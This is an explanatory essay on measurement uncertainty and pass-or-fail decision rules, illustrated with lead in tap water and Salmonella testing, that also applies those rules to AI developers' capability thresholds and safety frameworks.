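A Type A evaluation uses the statistics of repeated measurements. Suppose the laboratory has analysed one stable control sample on many days, with different analysts and batches of chemicals, and the results have a standard deviation of 3%. That 3% is the uncertainty from day-to-day variation, and the laboratory doesn't reduce it for the number of days because it analysed the customer's bottle only once. The 3% is also uncertain itself. According to JCGM, a standard deviation calculated from ten observations has a relative uncertainty of about 24%, and with 50 observations it is still about 10%.

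A Type B evaluation uses any other knowledge, such as a manufacturer's specification, a certificate, a handbook or professional experience. The laboratory calibrates its instrument with a bought solution of known lead content. The supplier's certificate gives that content to within 2%, with k = 2, so dividing by 2 gives a standard uncertainty of 1%. If a supplier gives only outer limits, say ±3%, and the laboratory has no reason to favour any value between them, it divides 3% by the square root of 3 and gets 1.7%.

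JCGM points out that a Type B evaluation can be just as reliable as a Type A evaluation, especially when the Type A evaluation rests on only a handful of repeat measurements, although people often assume that Type A is rigorous and Type B is guesswork. The labels describe how the laboratory got the number, not whether the effect is random or systematic, and the laboratory treats both types identically from here on.

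The third source, bias, needs both types. On four days, the laboratory analyses a reference material, a water sample with a certified lead content. With a day-to-day standard deviation of 3%, the average of the four results has a standard uncertainty of 3% divided by the square root of 4, or 1.5%. The certified value has its own standard uncertainty, say 2%, and the two combine to 2.5%. So even if the average matches the certified value, the laboratory can't rule out a small bias.

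Day-to-day variation would include calibration error if the laboratory opened a new lot of the calibration solution every few days. But Eurachem notes that a laboratory may check its method with a single lot, in which case any error in that lot affects every result equally and never appears as scatter. The laboratory therefore has to add the calibration uncertainty separately, without counting anything twice.

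### Combining and expanding

If the inputs are independent of one another, this formula combines their uncertainties:

u²(y) = (∂f/∂x₁)² · u²(x₁) + (∂f/∂x₂)² · u²(x₂) + … + (∂f/∂xₙ)² · u²(xₙ)

Each derivative measures how much the result changes when one input changes a little. The formula is an approximation that works well when the uncertainties are small or the model is close to a straight line. When a model contains only multiplication and division, as the lead model does, the relative uncertainty of the result is the square root of the sum of the squared relative uncertainties of the inputs. Laboratories often set out the calculation in a table called an uncertainty budget.

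| Source | Evaluation | Relative standard uncertainty | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-to-day variation | Type A | 3% | 9.00 |
| Bias against the reference material | Both | 2.5% | 6.25 |
| Calibration | Type B | 1% | 1.00 |
| Combined | | 4.0% | 16.25 |

The combined figure is lower than the 6.5% that simple addition would give, because independent errors are unlikely to all be large and in the same direction. Squaring also makes the largest source dominate, so even a perfect calibration solution would lower the laboratory's combined uncertainty only from 4.0% to 3.9%.

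The formula gives too small an answer if the inputs share an error. JCGM illustrates this with ten resistors of 1,000 ohms, all calibrated against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Connected in series, they have a combined uncertainty of 1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as independent would give 0.32 ohm, because adding the squares is correct only if the errors partly cancel, and they can't cancel when every resistor is wrong in the same way.

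For the lead result, 4.0% of 9.2 µg/L gives a standard uncertainty of 0.37 µg/L. The last step is to expand it:

U = k · u = 2 × 0.37 = 0.74 µg/L

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 8.5 to 9.9 µg/L. Given its data and its judgement about the sources of uncertainty on its list, the laboratory considers it about 95% probable that the concentration in the bottle lies in that range. This does not mean that 95% of glasses of water from the same tap would fall within it. JCGM avoids the term "confidence interval" because some of the inputs rest on judgement, and cautions that the 95% is rather uncertain. A k of 2 gives roughly 95% when the possible values follow roughly a bell curve and the laboratory has enough data behind its estimates. With only a few repeat measurements, the laboratory should use a larger k.

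The interval also makes no allowance for swapped bottles, or for any effect that the laboratory failed to recognise.

### From the bottle to the tap

The person who sent the bottle of water probably wants to know about the tap it came from. The Analytical Methods Committee's *Measurement uncertainty arising from sampling* (2008) argues that customers need the uncertainty of the whole process, because they use the result to make decisions about whatever was sampled.

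If sampling contributes an uncertainty of 8%, its square, 64, is added to the 16.25 already in the budget. This raises the combined uncertainty to 9.0% and U to about 1.65 µg/L, more than double the earlier figure. The interval now runs from about 7.6 to 10.8 µg/L. It includes the current European Union limit of 10 µg/L, which matters to anyone who has to declare a pass or a fail. Sampling accounts for 80% of the summed squares, and even a flawless laboratory couldn't get U below the 1.47 µg/L that comes from sampling alone.

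A laboratory can estimate the uncertainty from sampling with the method in the Royal Society of Chemistry's *The Duplicate Method for the estimation of measurement uncertainty arising from sampling*. In its usual form, someone takes two samples at each of several places, following the same instructions both times, and the laboratory analyses every sample twice. Disagreement between the two analyses of a sample comes from the laboratory, and any extra disagreement between the two samples from the same place comes from sampling.

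For lead at a household tap, 8% could well be too low. According to *Repeated home drinking water sampling to improve detection of particulate lead spikes*, the result at a single kitchen tap can depend on the flow rate, how long the water stood in the pipes, how much was run off before sampling, the temperature and the season. Samples taken in the same way on different days can also vary substantially, and researchers have attributed occasional spikes to particles of lead breaking loose. Soil can be just as difficult to sample. Ramsey and Argyraki (1997), in *Estimation of measurement uncertainty from field sampling*, reported very large discrepancies between estimates of the lead in one area of contaminated land.

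The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2020/2184* (2020) caps the expanded uncertainty for lead in drinking water at 30% of the legal limit, or 3 µg/L when the limit is 10 µg/L. The laboratory in the example meets this requirement easily. But the requirement applies only to the method of analysis, so a laboratory can satisfy it even if the sample in the bottle poorly represents the water at the tap.

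### The sentence about sampling

A laboratory that didn't take the sample often has no means of estimating the sampling uncertainty. ILAC (2021) suggests that accreditation bodies might encourage laboratories to disclose in the report any component they couldn't reasonably evaluate, and offers wording for sampling. A report on the lead sample could use it like this:

> Total lead in the sample as received: 9.20 µg/L ± 0.74 µg/L. The figure after ± is an expanded uncertainty (k = 2, approximately 95% confidence) and does not include uncertainty from sampling.

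The reader learns from the last sentence that the laboratory left out a component and that the uncertainty for the tap is larger than the printed 0.74. Without that sentence, the reader could easily take 9.20 ± 0.74 as a range for the tap.

This can change what someone does with the result. Suppose a landlord sends in a second bottle six months later and it measures 10.6 µg/L. The rise of 1.4 looks real if only the laboratory's uncertainties are counted, since the expanded uncertainty of the difference is then about 1.1. Including 8% for sampling in each result increases that uncertainty to about 2.5, and the rise could easily come from how somebody filled the two bottles. A landlord who had read the sentence would at least know to ask about sampling before replacing the pipes.

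The sentence doesn't give the size of the missing component, though, so a reader can't tell whether it is 1% or 50%. It would be more useful with an estimate or a note of who took the sample and how. The sentence is also only a suggestion, so an accredited laboratory can leave it out.

ILAC recommends that laboratories routinely report uncertainty, since they often can't know how a customer will use a result. If a laboratory doesn't do so routinely, ILAC wants accreditation bodies to check how it decides when to leave the uncertainty out.

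### When the measurand is vague

Suppose the customer had asked for "the lead concentration in the tap water at 14 Mill Lane". The first litre of the morning, after a night in the pipes, might contain 12 µg/L, and a litre drawn after running the tap for five minutes might contain 4 µg/L. Both answers are correct, and a better instrument would measure each litre more precisely without narrowing the gap between them. This is definitional uncertainty, the minimum uncertainty that remains however good the instrument is. JCGM gives the example of a metal sheet, whose thickness has no single value until someone specifies where to measure it. The remedy is a fuller definition, such as "the first litre from the cold kitchen tap after six hours without use". AI evaluators who set out to measure a model's "hacking ability" start from a similarly loose description.

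A precisely defined measurand can still be the wrong one for the customer. *True exposure to lead at the tap* compared several sampling protocols with proportional sampling, which collects a share of the water that a household actually uses. Samples taken after five minutes of flushing underestimated lead exposure by 47% on average. People rarely run a tap that long before filling a glass, and the researchers found full flushing in only 0.26% of tap uses. A laboratory could report "lead after five minutes of flushing" with a small and correct uncertainty, but a parent who took the figure as the lead level in the water their children drink would be badly misled. The duplicate method wouldn't reveal the problem, because both bottles would come from flushed pipes.

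The word "total" also needs care. *Lead exposure through Drinking Water* (Triantafyllidou, Lambrinidou and Edwards) reports a laboratory simulation in which standard US protocols were found to potentially miss 80% of the lead in water when it is present as particles. If a laboratory used such a protocol and called the result total lead, an uncertainty of 8% would not account for the lead the protocol might have missed.

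Some quantities are defined by the method used to measure them. For example, chemists may measure the chromium that a particular acid extracts from soil under set conditions, rather than the total. With a different acid, they would be measuring a different quantity. In such cases, Eurachem requires the report to specify the method and the conditions that define the quantity.

### Traceability and known biases

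Two laboratories that report lead in micrograms per litre need some assurance that they mean the same thing by that unit. Traceability provides this through a chain of comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty, that connects a result to a recognised reference. A laboratory compares the water sample with its calibration solution, which the supplier has compared with a more accurate standard. At the top of the chain, a national institute might weigh out very pure lead, which ties the result to the kilogram.

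An error near the top of the chain would affect everyone below. Uncertainty also accumulates along the chain, so each user needs the figure from the step before. JCGM therefore wants k printed every time, so that the next laboratory can divide the reported uncertainty by k to recover the standard uncertainty. According to Eurachem's *Task Views*, the duty to state uncertainty on every calibration certificate also applies to producers of reference materials.

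Traceability doesn't remove a bias in the method itself. If the laboratory's average result for the reference material is 97% of the certified value, the 3% shortfall is within about twice its standard uncertainty of 2.5%, so Eurachem would allow the laboratory to treat recovery as complete. An average of 90% would be too low to attribute to chance. The preferred course is then to correct the lead result by dividing 9.2 µg/L by 0.9, which gives 10.2 µg/L with an expanded uncertainty of about 0.8 µg/L. The laboratory could also fix the method, or report the recovery separately and leave the correction to the customer.

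Some laboratories leave the result uncorrected and enlarge its uncertainty to cover the bias. By one of the formulas that Eurachem describes, the lead result would become 9.2 ± 2.0 µg/L, an interval from 7.2 to 11.2. Correcting the result instead gives an interval from 9.4 to 11.0. The enlarged interval includes many low values that the laboratory has good reason to doubt, and its midpoint is a figure the laboratory doesn't believe. Eurachem lists these drawbacks and accepts the practice only where the larger uncertainty is still small enough for the customer's purpose.

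### Do laboratories understate their uncertainty?

A laboratory can follow every step and still understate its uncertainty, because it can only include the sources it has thought of. For example, in 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the available measurements of the speed of light and recommended 299,776 km/s, give or take 4. The value is now fixed by definition at 299,792.458 km/s, so Birge was off by about four times his stated margin.

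Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, studied historical measurements and recommended values of several constants. They found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors, and compared this with the overconfidence that psychologists find when people estimate probabilities. Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, examined about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. If uncertainties are right and follow a bell curve, disagreements of five standard deviations should almost never happen, but they were up to 100,000 times as frequent as expected.

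Those findings probably exaggerate the problem for a routine test such as lead in water, where laboratories can buy reference materials and know from long experience what can go wrong. The physicists were often measuring something new and had nothing reliable to check it against. AI evaluators are closer to that position.

Proficiency tests can expose the problem in routine work. Suppose two laboratories receive portions of the same well-mixed water, and one reports 9.2 ± 0.74 µg/L and the other 11.0 ± 0.8 µg/L. The results differ by 1.8 µg/L, but the expanded uncertainty of that difference is only about 1.1 µg/L, so at least one laboratory has probably made a mistake or left something out of its budget. If this happens across many laboratories, mistakes become a less convincing explanation. Thompson and Ellison (2011) used the term "dark uncertainty" for the part of the uncertainty missing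 from the laboratories' own budgets. A laboratory that only repeated its own measurements could miss it indefinitely, because its results would keep agreeing with one another.

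## A result close to a legal limit: rules for declaring pass or fail

The landlord who sent in the bottle of tap water now has a result of 9.20 ± 0.74 µg/L, and probably just wants to know whether the water meets the legal limit of 10 µg/L. The whole 95% interval is below the limit, but including the uncertainty from sampling extends it past the limit. Whether the water passes depends on how the laboratory and the landlord have agreed to treat that uncertainty.

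### Who chooses the rule, and when

ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't require laboratories to give a pass-or-fail verdict, and for most calibrations they report only the result. When a customer asks for a verdict, the laboratory needs a decision rule for accounting for measurement uncertainty. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) brings together the standard's clauses on these rules. The laboratory must agree on the rule with the customer, unless the specification already contains one, and must consider how likely the rule is to produce a wrong verdict. The report must identify the rule, the results the verdict applies to, and the requirements the item met or failed.

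ILAC expects the laboratory and the customer to agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement, because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another. A customer who chose the rule after seeing the result could in effect choose whether it passes.

If the law prescribes a rule, the laboratory has to use it. Some published test standards also contain one. Otherwise the laboratory and the customer choose, and according to European Accreditation either can propose the rule as long as both agree. ILAC reasons that the recipient of the verdict specifies the rule and therefore takes the risk that the verdict is wrong. That seems fair for a factory that buys steel rods for its own use, but less convincing for a landlord whose tenants drink the water and had no say in the rule.

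A laboratory may print the limit next to the result and let the customer compare them, provided the report includes what the customer needs to do so, such as the uncertainty. But if the laboratory highlights a result in green or bold type, European Accreditation treats the highlighting as a declaration of pass or fail, and the laboratory needs a rule for making it.

### Simple acceptance

Under simple acceptance, any result on the right side of the limit passes, so 9.2 µg/L passes. This rule is also called "shared risk" because the producer and the user share the consequences of wrong verdicts. When a result falls exactly on the limit, the verdict has a 50% chance of being wrong.

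UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024) allows laboratories to use simple acceptance only with a condition on the uncertainty. In one of its examples, a vehicle passes if its measured weight is below 2,200 kg and the expanded uncertainty is no more than 100 kg. JCGM describes a similar rule for the legal inspection of measuring instruments, in which the expanded uncertainty may be at most a third of the largest error allowed for the instrument.

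The European cap on expanded uncertainty for lead, 3 µg/L, is loose enough to leave a substantial risk of wrongly passing a sample. If a laboratory's uncertainty was right at the cap and it used simple acceptance, a result of 9.2 µg/L would pass with about a 30% chance that the true concentration was over the limit.

### Guard bands

A guard band is a margin between the legal limit and a stricter limit that the laboratory uses for acceptance. Its usual width is U, the expanded uncertainty. For the water in the bottle, the stricter limit is 10 − 0.74 = 9.26 µg/L, so a result of 9.2 passes. For a verdict on the tap, U also includes sampling, which raises it to 1.65 and lowers the stricter limit to 8.35 µg/L, so the same result fails. The laboratory and customer therefore also need to agree in advance whether the verdict is about the bottle or the tap.

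ILAC lists several common widths with the highest chance of error that each allows. Here they are, applied to the result of 9.2 µg/L:

| Width of guard band | Highest chance of error | Bottle only (U = 0.74) | Tap (U = 1.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 U | 0.16% (wrong pass) | Limit 8.89: fail | Limit 7.53: fail |
| U | 2.5% (wrong pass) | Limit 9.26: pass | Limit 8.35: fail |
| 0.83 U | 5% (wrong pass) | Limit 9.39: pass | Limit 8.63: fail |
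| None (simple acceptance) | 50% (wrong pass) | Limit 10: pass | Limit 10: pass |
| −U | 2.5% (wrong fail) | Limit 10.74: pass | Limit 11.65: pass |

In the last row the guard band is on the other side of the limit, so an item fails only if there is strong evidence against it. Speed enforcement is a typical use. JCGM works through an example in which a police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only for measured speeds of about 107 km/h or more.

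### How likely is it that the water is over the limit?

The bottle's standard uncertainty is 0.37 µg/L, so the limit of 10 µg/L is slightly more than two standard uncertainties above the result. This gives about a 1.6% chance that the true concentration in the bottle exceeds the limit. For the tap, the standard uncertainty is 0.82 µg/L and the chance is about 17%.

Both figures assume that the possible values follow a bell curve, and the choice of curve can change a verdict. UKAS gives the example of a motor oil whose viscosity must lie between 12.5 and 16.3 mm²/s. The laboratory measures 13.6 with a standard uncertainty of 1.8. A bell curve gives a 66% chance that the oil meets the specification. A curve with fatter tails, the kind statisticians use when an uncertainty comes from only about four measurements, gives 59%. If the agreed rule is to accept at 60% or above, the oil passes with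 the first curve and fails with the second. Lead levels at a tap can spike, so a bell curve is a doubtful choice there and the 17% is a rough figure.

The calculation also assumes that the laboratory has included every important source of uncertainty and corrected for any bias it knows about. The calculation uses no information about the water except the measurement. Suppose earlier surveys of similar taps in the district found an average of 5 µg/L, with a standard deviation of 2 µg/L. High values would then be rare, and combining the surveys with the new result would lower the chance for this tap from 17% to about 3%, if both follow bell curves. A laboratory that receives one bottle from a stranger usually has no such survey data.

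### Wrong passes and wrong fails

If the water wrongly passes, the tenants drink too much lead, and if it wrongly fails, the landlord may pay to replace pipes that were fine. JCGM calls the chances of these two errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, after the people each error usually harms.

A guard band lowers the risk of either a false pass or a false fail, but raises the risk of the other. Under the guard band for the tap, the water fails even though there is about an 83% chance that it meets the limit. Whether that is sensible depends on how bad each error would be. JCGM treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision rather than a technical one. UKAS gives the extreme example of a gold miner who sorts ore by density. The ore is so valuable that the miner keeps any sample with at least a 0.5% chance of being gold, and so accepts up to a 99.5% chance that a sample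 he keeps isn't gold.

ILAC points out that wrong fails can be expensive too, though a customer may at first worry only about wrong passes. When a laboratory fails a factory's measuring instrument, the factory has to find out which of its products the instrument affected, and may have to recall them. A more precise measurement would reduce both risks, but it costs more.

### Rules with a third outcome

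A rule can also have outcomes between pass and fail. In one of UKAS's examples, a pressure must not exceed 120 kPa. If the expanded uncertainty is no more than 2 kPa, the item passes at a measured 120 kPa or less and fails above 130 kPa. In every other case the laboratory tests again. ILAC describes a rule with four outcomes, in which a result inside the guard band is a "conditional pass" and a result just over the limit is a "conditional fail". If the uncertainty includes sampling, the landlord's water would get a conditional pass, because 9.2 lies between 8.35 and 10.

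More testing can settle the matter. Suppose someone fills nine bottles at the tap on different days, the laboratory analyses each on a different day, and the average is again 9.2 µg/L. Averaging reduces the effect of variation between samples and between days, but not the laboratory's bias or calibration errors. U falls from 1.65 to about 0.72, the stricter limit rises to 9.28, and the tap passes.

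But the rule has to specify what happens to the earlier results. If the landlord can keep sending in bottles until one passes, and count only that result, the guard band loses much of its value. A bad tap with a 2.5% chance of passing on each independent try has about a 12% chance of passing at least once in five tries. Averaging all the results, including the first, avoids this problem.

### The customer who wants to ignore uncertainty

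Customers sometimes ask a laboratory to ignore uncertainty when declaring pass or fail. UKAS describes a hypothetical customer who wants to know whether a thread can hold a load of 10 newtons and points out that the test standard doesn't mention uncertainty. The laboratory explains that it can't give an accredited verdict without accounting for uncertainty. It can measure the load to within 0.1 newtons, so it proposes to apply 10.1 newtons instead. If the thread holds, there is only about a 2.3% chance that the true load was below 10 newtons. The customer agrees, having assumed that an accredited laboratory's measurements would be good enough.

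UKAS argues that a customer who insists on simple acceptance with no condition on uncertainty can't accept the risk, because nobody knows what the risk is. In its example, a quantity must lie within 1 of zero and the measured value is 0.5. If the standard uncertainty is 0.1, the item almost certainly meets the requirement. If the uncertainty is 2, the chance that it does is 37%, and if the uncertainty is 10, the chance is 8%. Simple acceptance passes the item in all three cases. Printing the uncertainty next to the verdict doesn't make the rule valid, since the uncertainty played no part in the decision. If a standard states that uncertainty has been "taken into account", UKAS also requires it to explain how.

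The argument is sound, but the requirement is weaker than it seems. A cap on uncertainty makes the risk of a wrong pass calculable but not necessarily small, because the two sides can agree on as loose a cap as they like. The laboratory also doesn't always have to calculate its uncertainty. JCGM describes a practice in electrical testing in which laboratories control their equipment, room conditions and staff so tightly that they treat the remaining uncertainty as negligible. Customers then rely on those controls being as good as the laboratory believes.

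### The same problem at a capability threshold

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe dangerous levels of capability (thresholds) and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 50% success on a set of dangerous tasks, and its new model completes 41 of 100. Under simple acceptance, the model passes because its score is below the threshold. But with 100 tasks, chance variation alone produces an expanded uncertainty of about 10 percentage points. With a guard band of that width, the model would have to score about 40% or less to pass, so it doesn't pass.

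With ILAC's narrower band, which allows up to a 5% chance of a wrong pass, the stricter limit is almost 42% and the model passes. A developer that chose between these two respectable rules after seeing the score could get either verdict. It could also agree in advance to use simple acceptance with an expanded uncertainty of no more than 5 points, which would require nearly 400 tasks.

None of these guard bands allows for weak elicitation. If better prompts and tools would have raised the score by 10 points, the model's real ability on these tasks is around 51%, over the threshold. Weak elicitation biases scores downward, so a developer would have to either estimate the shortfall and add it to the score or widen the guard band to cover it.

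A wrong pass here means the developer releases a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, and the harm falls mostly on other people. After a wrong fail, the developer loses time and money, and new safeguards may block legitimate users' work. The developer usually chooses the rule, so its position is much like the landlord's.

### What developers' frameworks specify

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 contains no such decision rule. The company writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make "a strong argument" that they have contained the risk. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. In some circumstances,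 the board and a separate trust must also approve the report.

One of the thresholds does include numbers. Anthropic would consider AI research dramatically accelerated if AI capabilities were advancing at twice the earlier pace and it was "plausible" that automation was a substantial cause. "Plausible" is a low standard of proof, so the wording on cause leans towards caution. But two people could easily disagree about whether automation's role was "plausible", and Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to apply.

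Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, was closer to laboratory practice. It relied on tests specified in advance and included a kind of guard band, a "6× buffer", which roughly meant that a model should still be below the threshold after a sixfold increase in effective training compute. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise one. Anthropic (2026) also admits in its log of changes that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Under a later version of the policy, the company could release a model without stricter safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which amounts to a guard band of unspecified width.

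Anthropic has also used something like a conditional pass. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic set that trigger, though a loose one, before it had the new model's results.

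OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could introduce new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides for indicator thresholds, which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached one of these levels. These thresholds supply much of a decision rule, but the framework doesn't seem to specify how a score's uncertainty should affect the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, notes that the document doesn't detail the capability evaluations.

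In practice, OpenAI has put the burden of proof on showing that a capability is absent. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), it announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its coming Astra model. This has the same effect as a guard band, since a model whose result is in doubt counts as over the threshold. But "cannot rule out" doesn't specify how small the chance would have to be before OpenAI considered the capability ruled out, so outsiders can't check whether it would treat the next model the same way.

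The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for early-warning tests with an alert threshold, meant to flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level. An alert set below the level of concern is again a kind of guard band. As with OpenAI's indicators, the document didn't specify how uncertain a score could be before the company stopped relying on it.

### Are thresholds too complicated for a rule?

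Anthropic's reasons for abandoning fixed tests are also reasons to doubt that decision rules suit AI. Anthropic argues that tests specified in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold requires, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one. A threshold such as "could significantly help someone with basic training make a biological weapon" isn't a score, so experts have to apply it by weighing benchmark results, uplift studies, red-teaming and their knowledge of how weapons programmes fail. JCGM's procedures, by contrast, are for a single quantity with essentially one true value.

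That rules out copying the lead calculation. But laboratories also need decision rules for tests whose result is a person's judgement. UKAS describes a test in which an inspector examines an artificially aged textile and classifies the fading as none, mild, moderate, strong or total. The laboratory can't calculate an uncertainty for "moderate", so it sets limits for what it can measure, such as the soaking time and the drying temperature, and caps the uncertainty of each. It also checks the inspector on samples whose correct classification it knows, and can report that the inspector gets fewer than 0.5% of them wrong.

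A developer could likewise set minimum conditions for the evidence, such as how much elicitation its testers must do before a low score counts. Checking the experts' judgment would be harder. The developer could give them anonymised results from old tests of models whose abilities have since become clear, and see how often they reach the right verdict. There are few such models, and experts might recognise them, so the error rate would be very rough, though still more than readers have now.

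The developer could also decide in advance what to do when the evidence is mixed. For the invented threshold of 50%, a rule might read:

- Below the threshold: the model scores 40% or less after the agreed elicitation, and no expert on the panel identifies a credible route to serious harm that the tests missed.
- Above the threshold: the model scores 60% or more, or most of the panel judges that it has the capability.
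- Anything else: the developer applies the stricter safeguards while testers gather more evidence, and counts all the results, including the first.

The numbers and the make-up of the panel would be open to argument. The last line matters most, because it specifies who bears the risk when a result is uncertain, before anyone knows which model will benefit.

Laboratories agree a rule for each job, so frequent changes to tests needn't stop a developer from setting one. It could publish its rule just before testing a model, keep it fixed until the verdict, and write a new one for the next model. If a new risk emerged during testing, the developer could still act more cautiously than the rule required and explain why. If experts' judgement went beyond what the agreed criteria could settle, the developer could follow European Accreditation's advice to laboratories and label that part of its verdict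 as an opinion.

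## Salmonella "not detected": what a negative result covers

The landlord's laboratory had to decide whether the lead it found was too much. With Salmonella, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, the usual aim is to have none. A laboratory can't show that a whole batch of milk powder contains none, because testing uses up the food. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 2073/2005* (2005) therefore requires tests on samples. A batch of milk powder passes if the laboratory tests five samples and the result for each is "Not detected in 25 g".

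The original version of the European Commission's law required "Absence in 25 g" for Salmonella, although it already used "not detected" for bacterial toxins in cheese. A 2019 amendment replaced "absence" with "not detected" throughout the table of limits. The new wording describes the result of testing a sample rather than the food itself.

### Amount, method and sample

A reader can learn almost nothing from "not detected" without knowing the amount tested, because a small portion can easily miss the bacteria in a batch. Suppose a batch contains one live Salmonella cell per kilogram, scattered at random. Five 25 g portions, 125 g in total, have only about a 12% chance of containing a cell, so even a perfect test would pass the batch about 88% of the time. The law requires 30 portions for dried formula for young babies, which raises the chance of catching a cell to 53%. It requires only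 10 g per portion for minced beef that people will cook.

The law also specifies the method, ISO's *Microbiology of the food chain* (2017). A technician mixes the 25 g with 225 ml of nutrient broth and keeps the mixture warm for about 18 hours, so that even a few weakened cells can multiply. The technician then transfers some of it to broths that favour Salmonella over other bacteria, spreads samples from these on plates, and runs further tests on any suspicious colonies. The method doesn't suit every strain equally well. One of the permitted growth media works only for strains that can swim, and there is a separate procedure for the type that causes typhoid.

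ISO defines detection as finding Salmonella in a particular amount of material using ISO's method. That method does not cover sampling, so a correct "not detected" result may be poor evidence about the rest of the batch if all the samples came from the top of one sack.

### How laboratories find out what a method misses

To learn how often a method misses Salmonella, a laboratory needs food that it knows is contaminated, and naturally contaminated food is scarce. In ADRIA's *Summary Report for the ISO 16140-2 validation of Salmofast PCR method* (2026), an accredited French laboratory compared a new DNA test with the standard method. It tested 96 samples of food and factory residues without adding Salmonella, and only six were contaminated. It deliberately contaminated another 294, mostly with three cells or fewer.

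Bacteria in real food have usually been chilled, dried or heated, and they grow less readily than healthy bacteria from a laboratory culture. Using only healthy bacteria would therefore make the test look better than it is. ADRIA injured some of the bacteria with heat before adding them to the food. It added others directly and then stored the food, for two weeks if the product was dry.

One figure from a study like this is the detection limit, the smallest amount that the method finds with a stated probability. Food laboratories often use a probability of 50%, and the limit is then called the LOD50. Mooijman, Pielaat and Kuijpers (2019) calculated it for the standard method in *Validation of EN ISO 6579-1*. ADRIA estimated it at 0.6 cells per portion for the standard method and 0.8 for the new one.

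The limit can be below one cell because it is an average over many portions. If portions contain λ cells on average, scattered at random, a fraction e^(−λ) of them contain none. A perfect method would therefore find half the portions positive at λ = 0.69, where e^(−λ) = 0.5. Given the uncertainty of the estimate, the standard method performs about as well as a perfect one.

Even a perfect method needs an average of three cells per portion to find 95% of portions positive, because e^(−λ) = 0.05 when λ is about 3. Readers who assume that a method with a detection limit of 0.6 reliably finds anything above 0.6 are therefore wrong by a factor of about four. *Multiplex Detection of Salmonella spp., E. coli O157 and L. monocytogenes* avoids this problem by giving both levels for one type of Salmonella in infant formula, with 50% detection at 0.49 cells per 25 g and 95% detection at 2.1.

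The detection limit also depends on the food. *A comparative study of cultural methods for the detection of Salmonella* compared three methods on animal feed. The methods detected Salmonella at 1 to 10 cells per 25 g in rapeseed meal, but only at 10 to 1,000 cells per 25 g in palm kernel meal.

The other figure is the false-negative rate, the share of contaminated samples that the method misses. Sensitivity is the share it finds. ADRIA's new test had a sensitivity of 93% or 94%, depending on the machine, and the standard method did about equally well. But a sample counted as contaminated only if at least one of the two methods found Salmonella in it. Of the 294 samples that ADRIA contaminated on purpose, 99 tested negative by both methods and counted as clean. The doses were so small that many of these samples probably contained no living cell by the time of the test, but both methods may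 have missed some that did. If all 99 were misses, the new test's sensitivity would be only about 63%. The true figure is probably much closer to 94%, but this study doesn't establish that.

ADRIA also found that the new test missed too many contaminated samples of raw poultry and that something in dust interfered with the DNA reaction. The front page of the report states both exclusions, so a poultry processor will see them before any percentages. AI evaluators rarely mention a coverage gap in the titles of their reports.

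### Why there is no plus-or-minus figure

A lead result can be slightly too high or too low, but "not detected" is either right or wrong, so adding "± 8%" to it would be meaningless. The hours in warm broth also destroy any information about how many cells the portion started with. ILAC therefore advises that for tests with yes-or-no results, the probabilities of a false positive and a false negative may be more relevant than an expanded uncertainty.

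Measuring those probabilities can take many tests. To estimate a false-positive rate of 1% to within half its value, with 95% confidence, a laboratory would need about 1,500 tests on samples it knew to be clean. Chemical methods often have even lower error rates. According to the University of Lisbon's *Eurachem/CITAC guide on assessing the performance and uncertainty in qualitative chemical analysis*, a summary of guidance for chemists, the number of tests needed can be unfeasible, and laboratories can sometimes simulate the instrument's signal instead.

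In daily work, negative results also tend to get less scrutiny than positive ones. The Salmonella method includes extra tests to confirm a suspicious colony, but a plate with no suspicious colonies gets no further testing. Similarly, in AI evaluations, people often review only the answers that an automated grader flags as harmful.

### From the portions to the batch

Suppose a fraction p of all the 25 g portions in a batch is contaminated, the test finds a fraction s of contaminated portions, and the laboratory tests n portions chosen at random. Each portion has a chance s·p of testing positive. All n are negative with probability (1 − s·p)^n, so the chance of at least one detection is:

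1 − (1 − s·p)^n

With p = 5% and n = 60, a perfect test detects the contamination 95% of the time. If s is 0.7, this falls to 88%, and the laboratory needs 85 portions to reach 95% again. The table includes n = 5 and n = 30, the numbers of portions the law requires for different foods. The last column shows how much contamination a perfect test could miss.

| Portions tested | Chance of detection, perfect test (p = 5%) | Chance of detection, s = 0.7 (p = 5%) | 95% upper bound on p if all are negative, perfect test |
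|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 16% | 45% |
| 30 | 79% | 66% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 95% | 88% | 4.9% |

Five portions can therefore all test negative even when almost half the batch is contaminated. The five samples the law requires make more sense as a regular check on a factory that also controls its hygiene than as proof that one batch is free of Salmonella.

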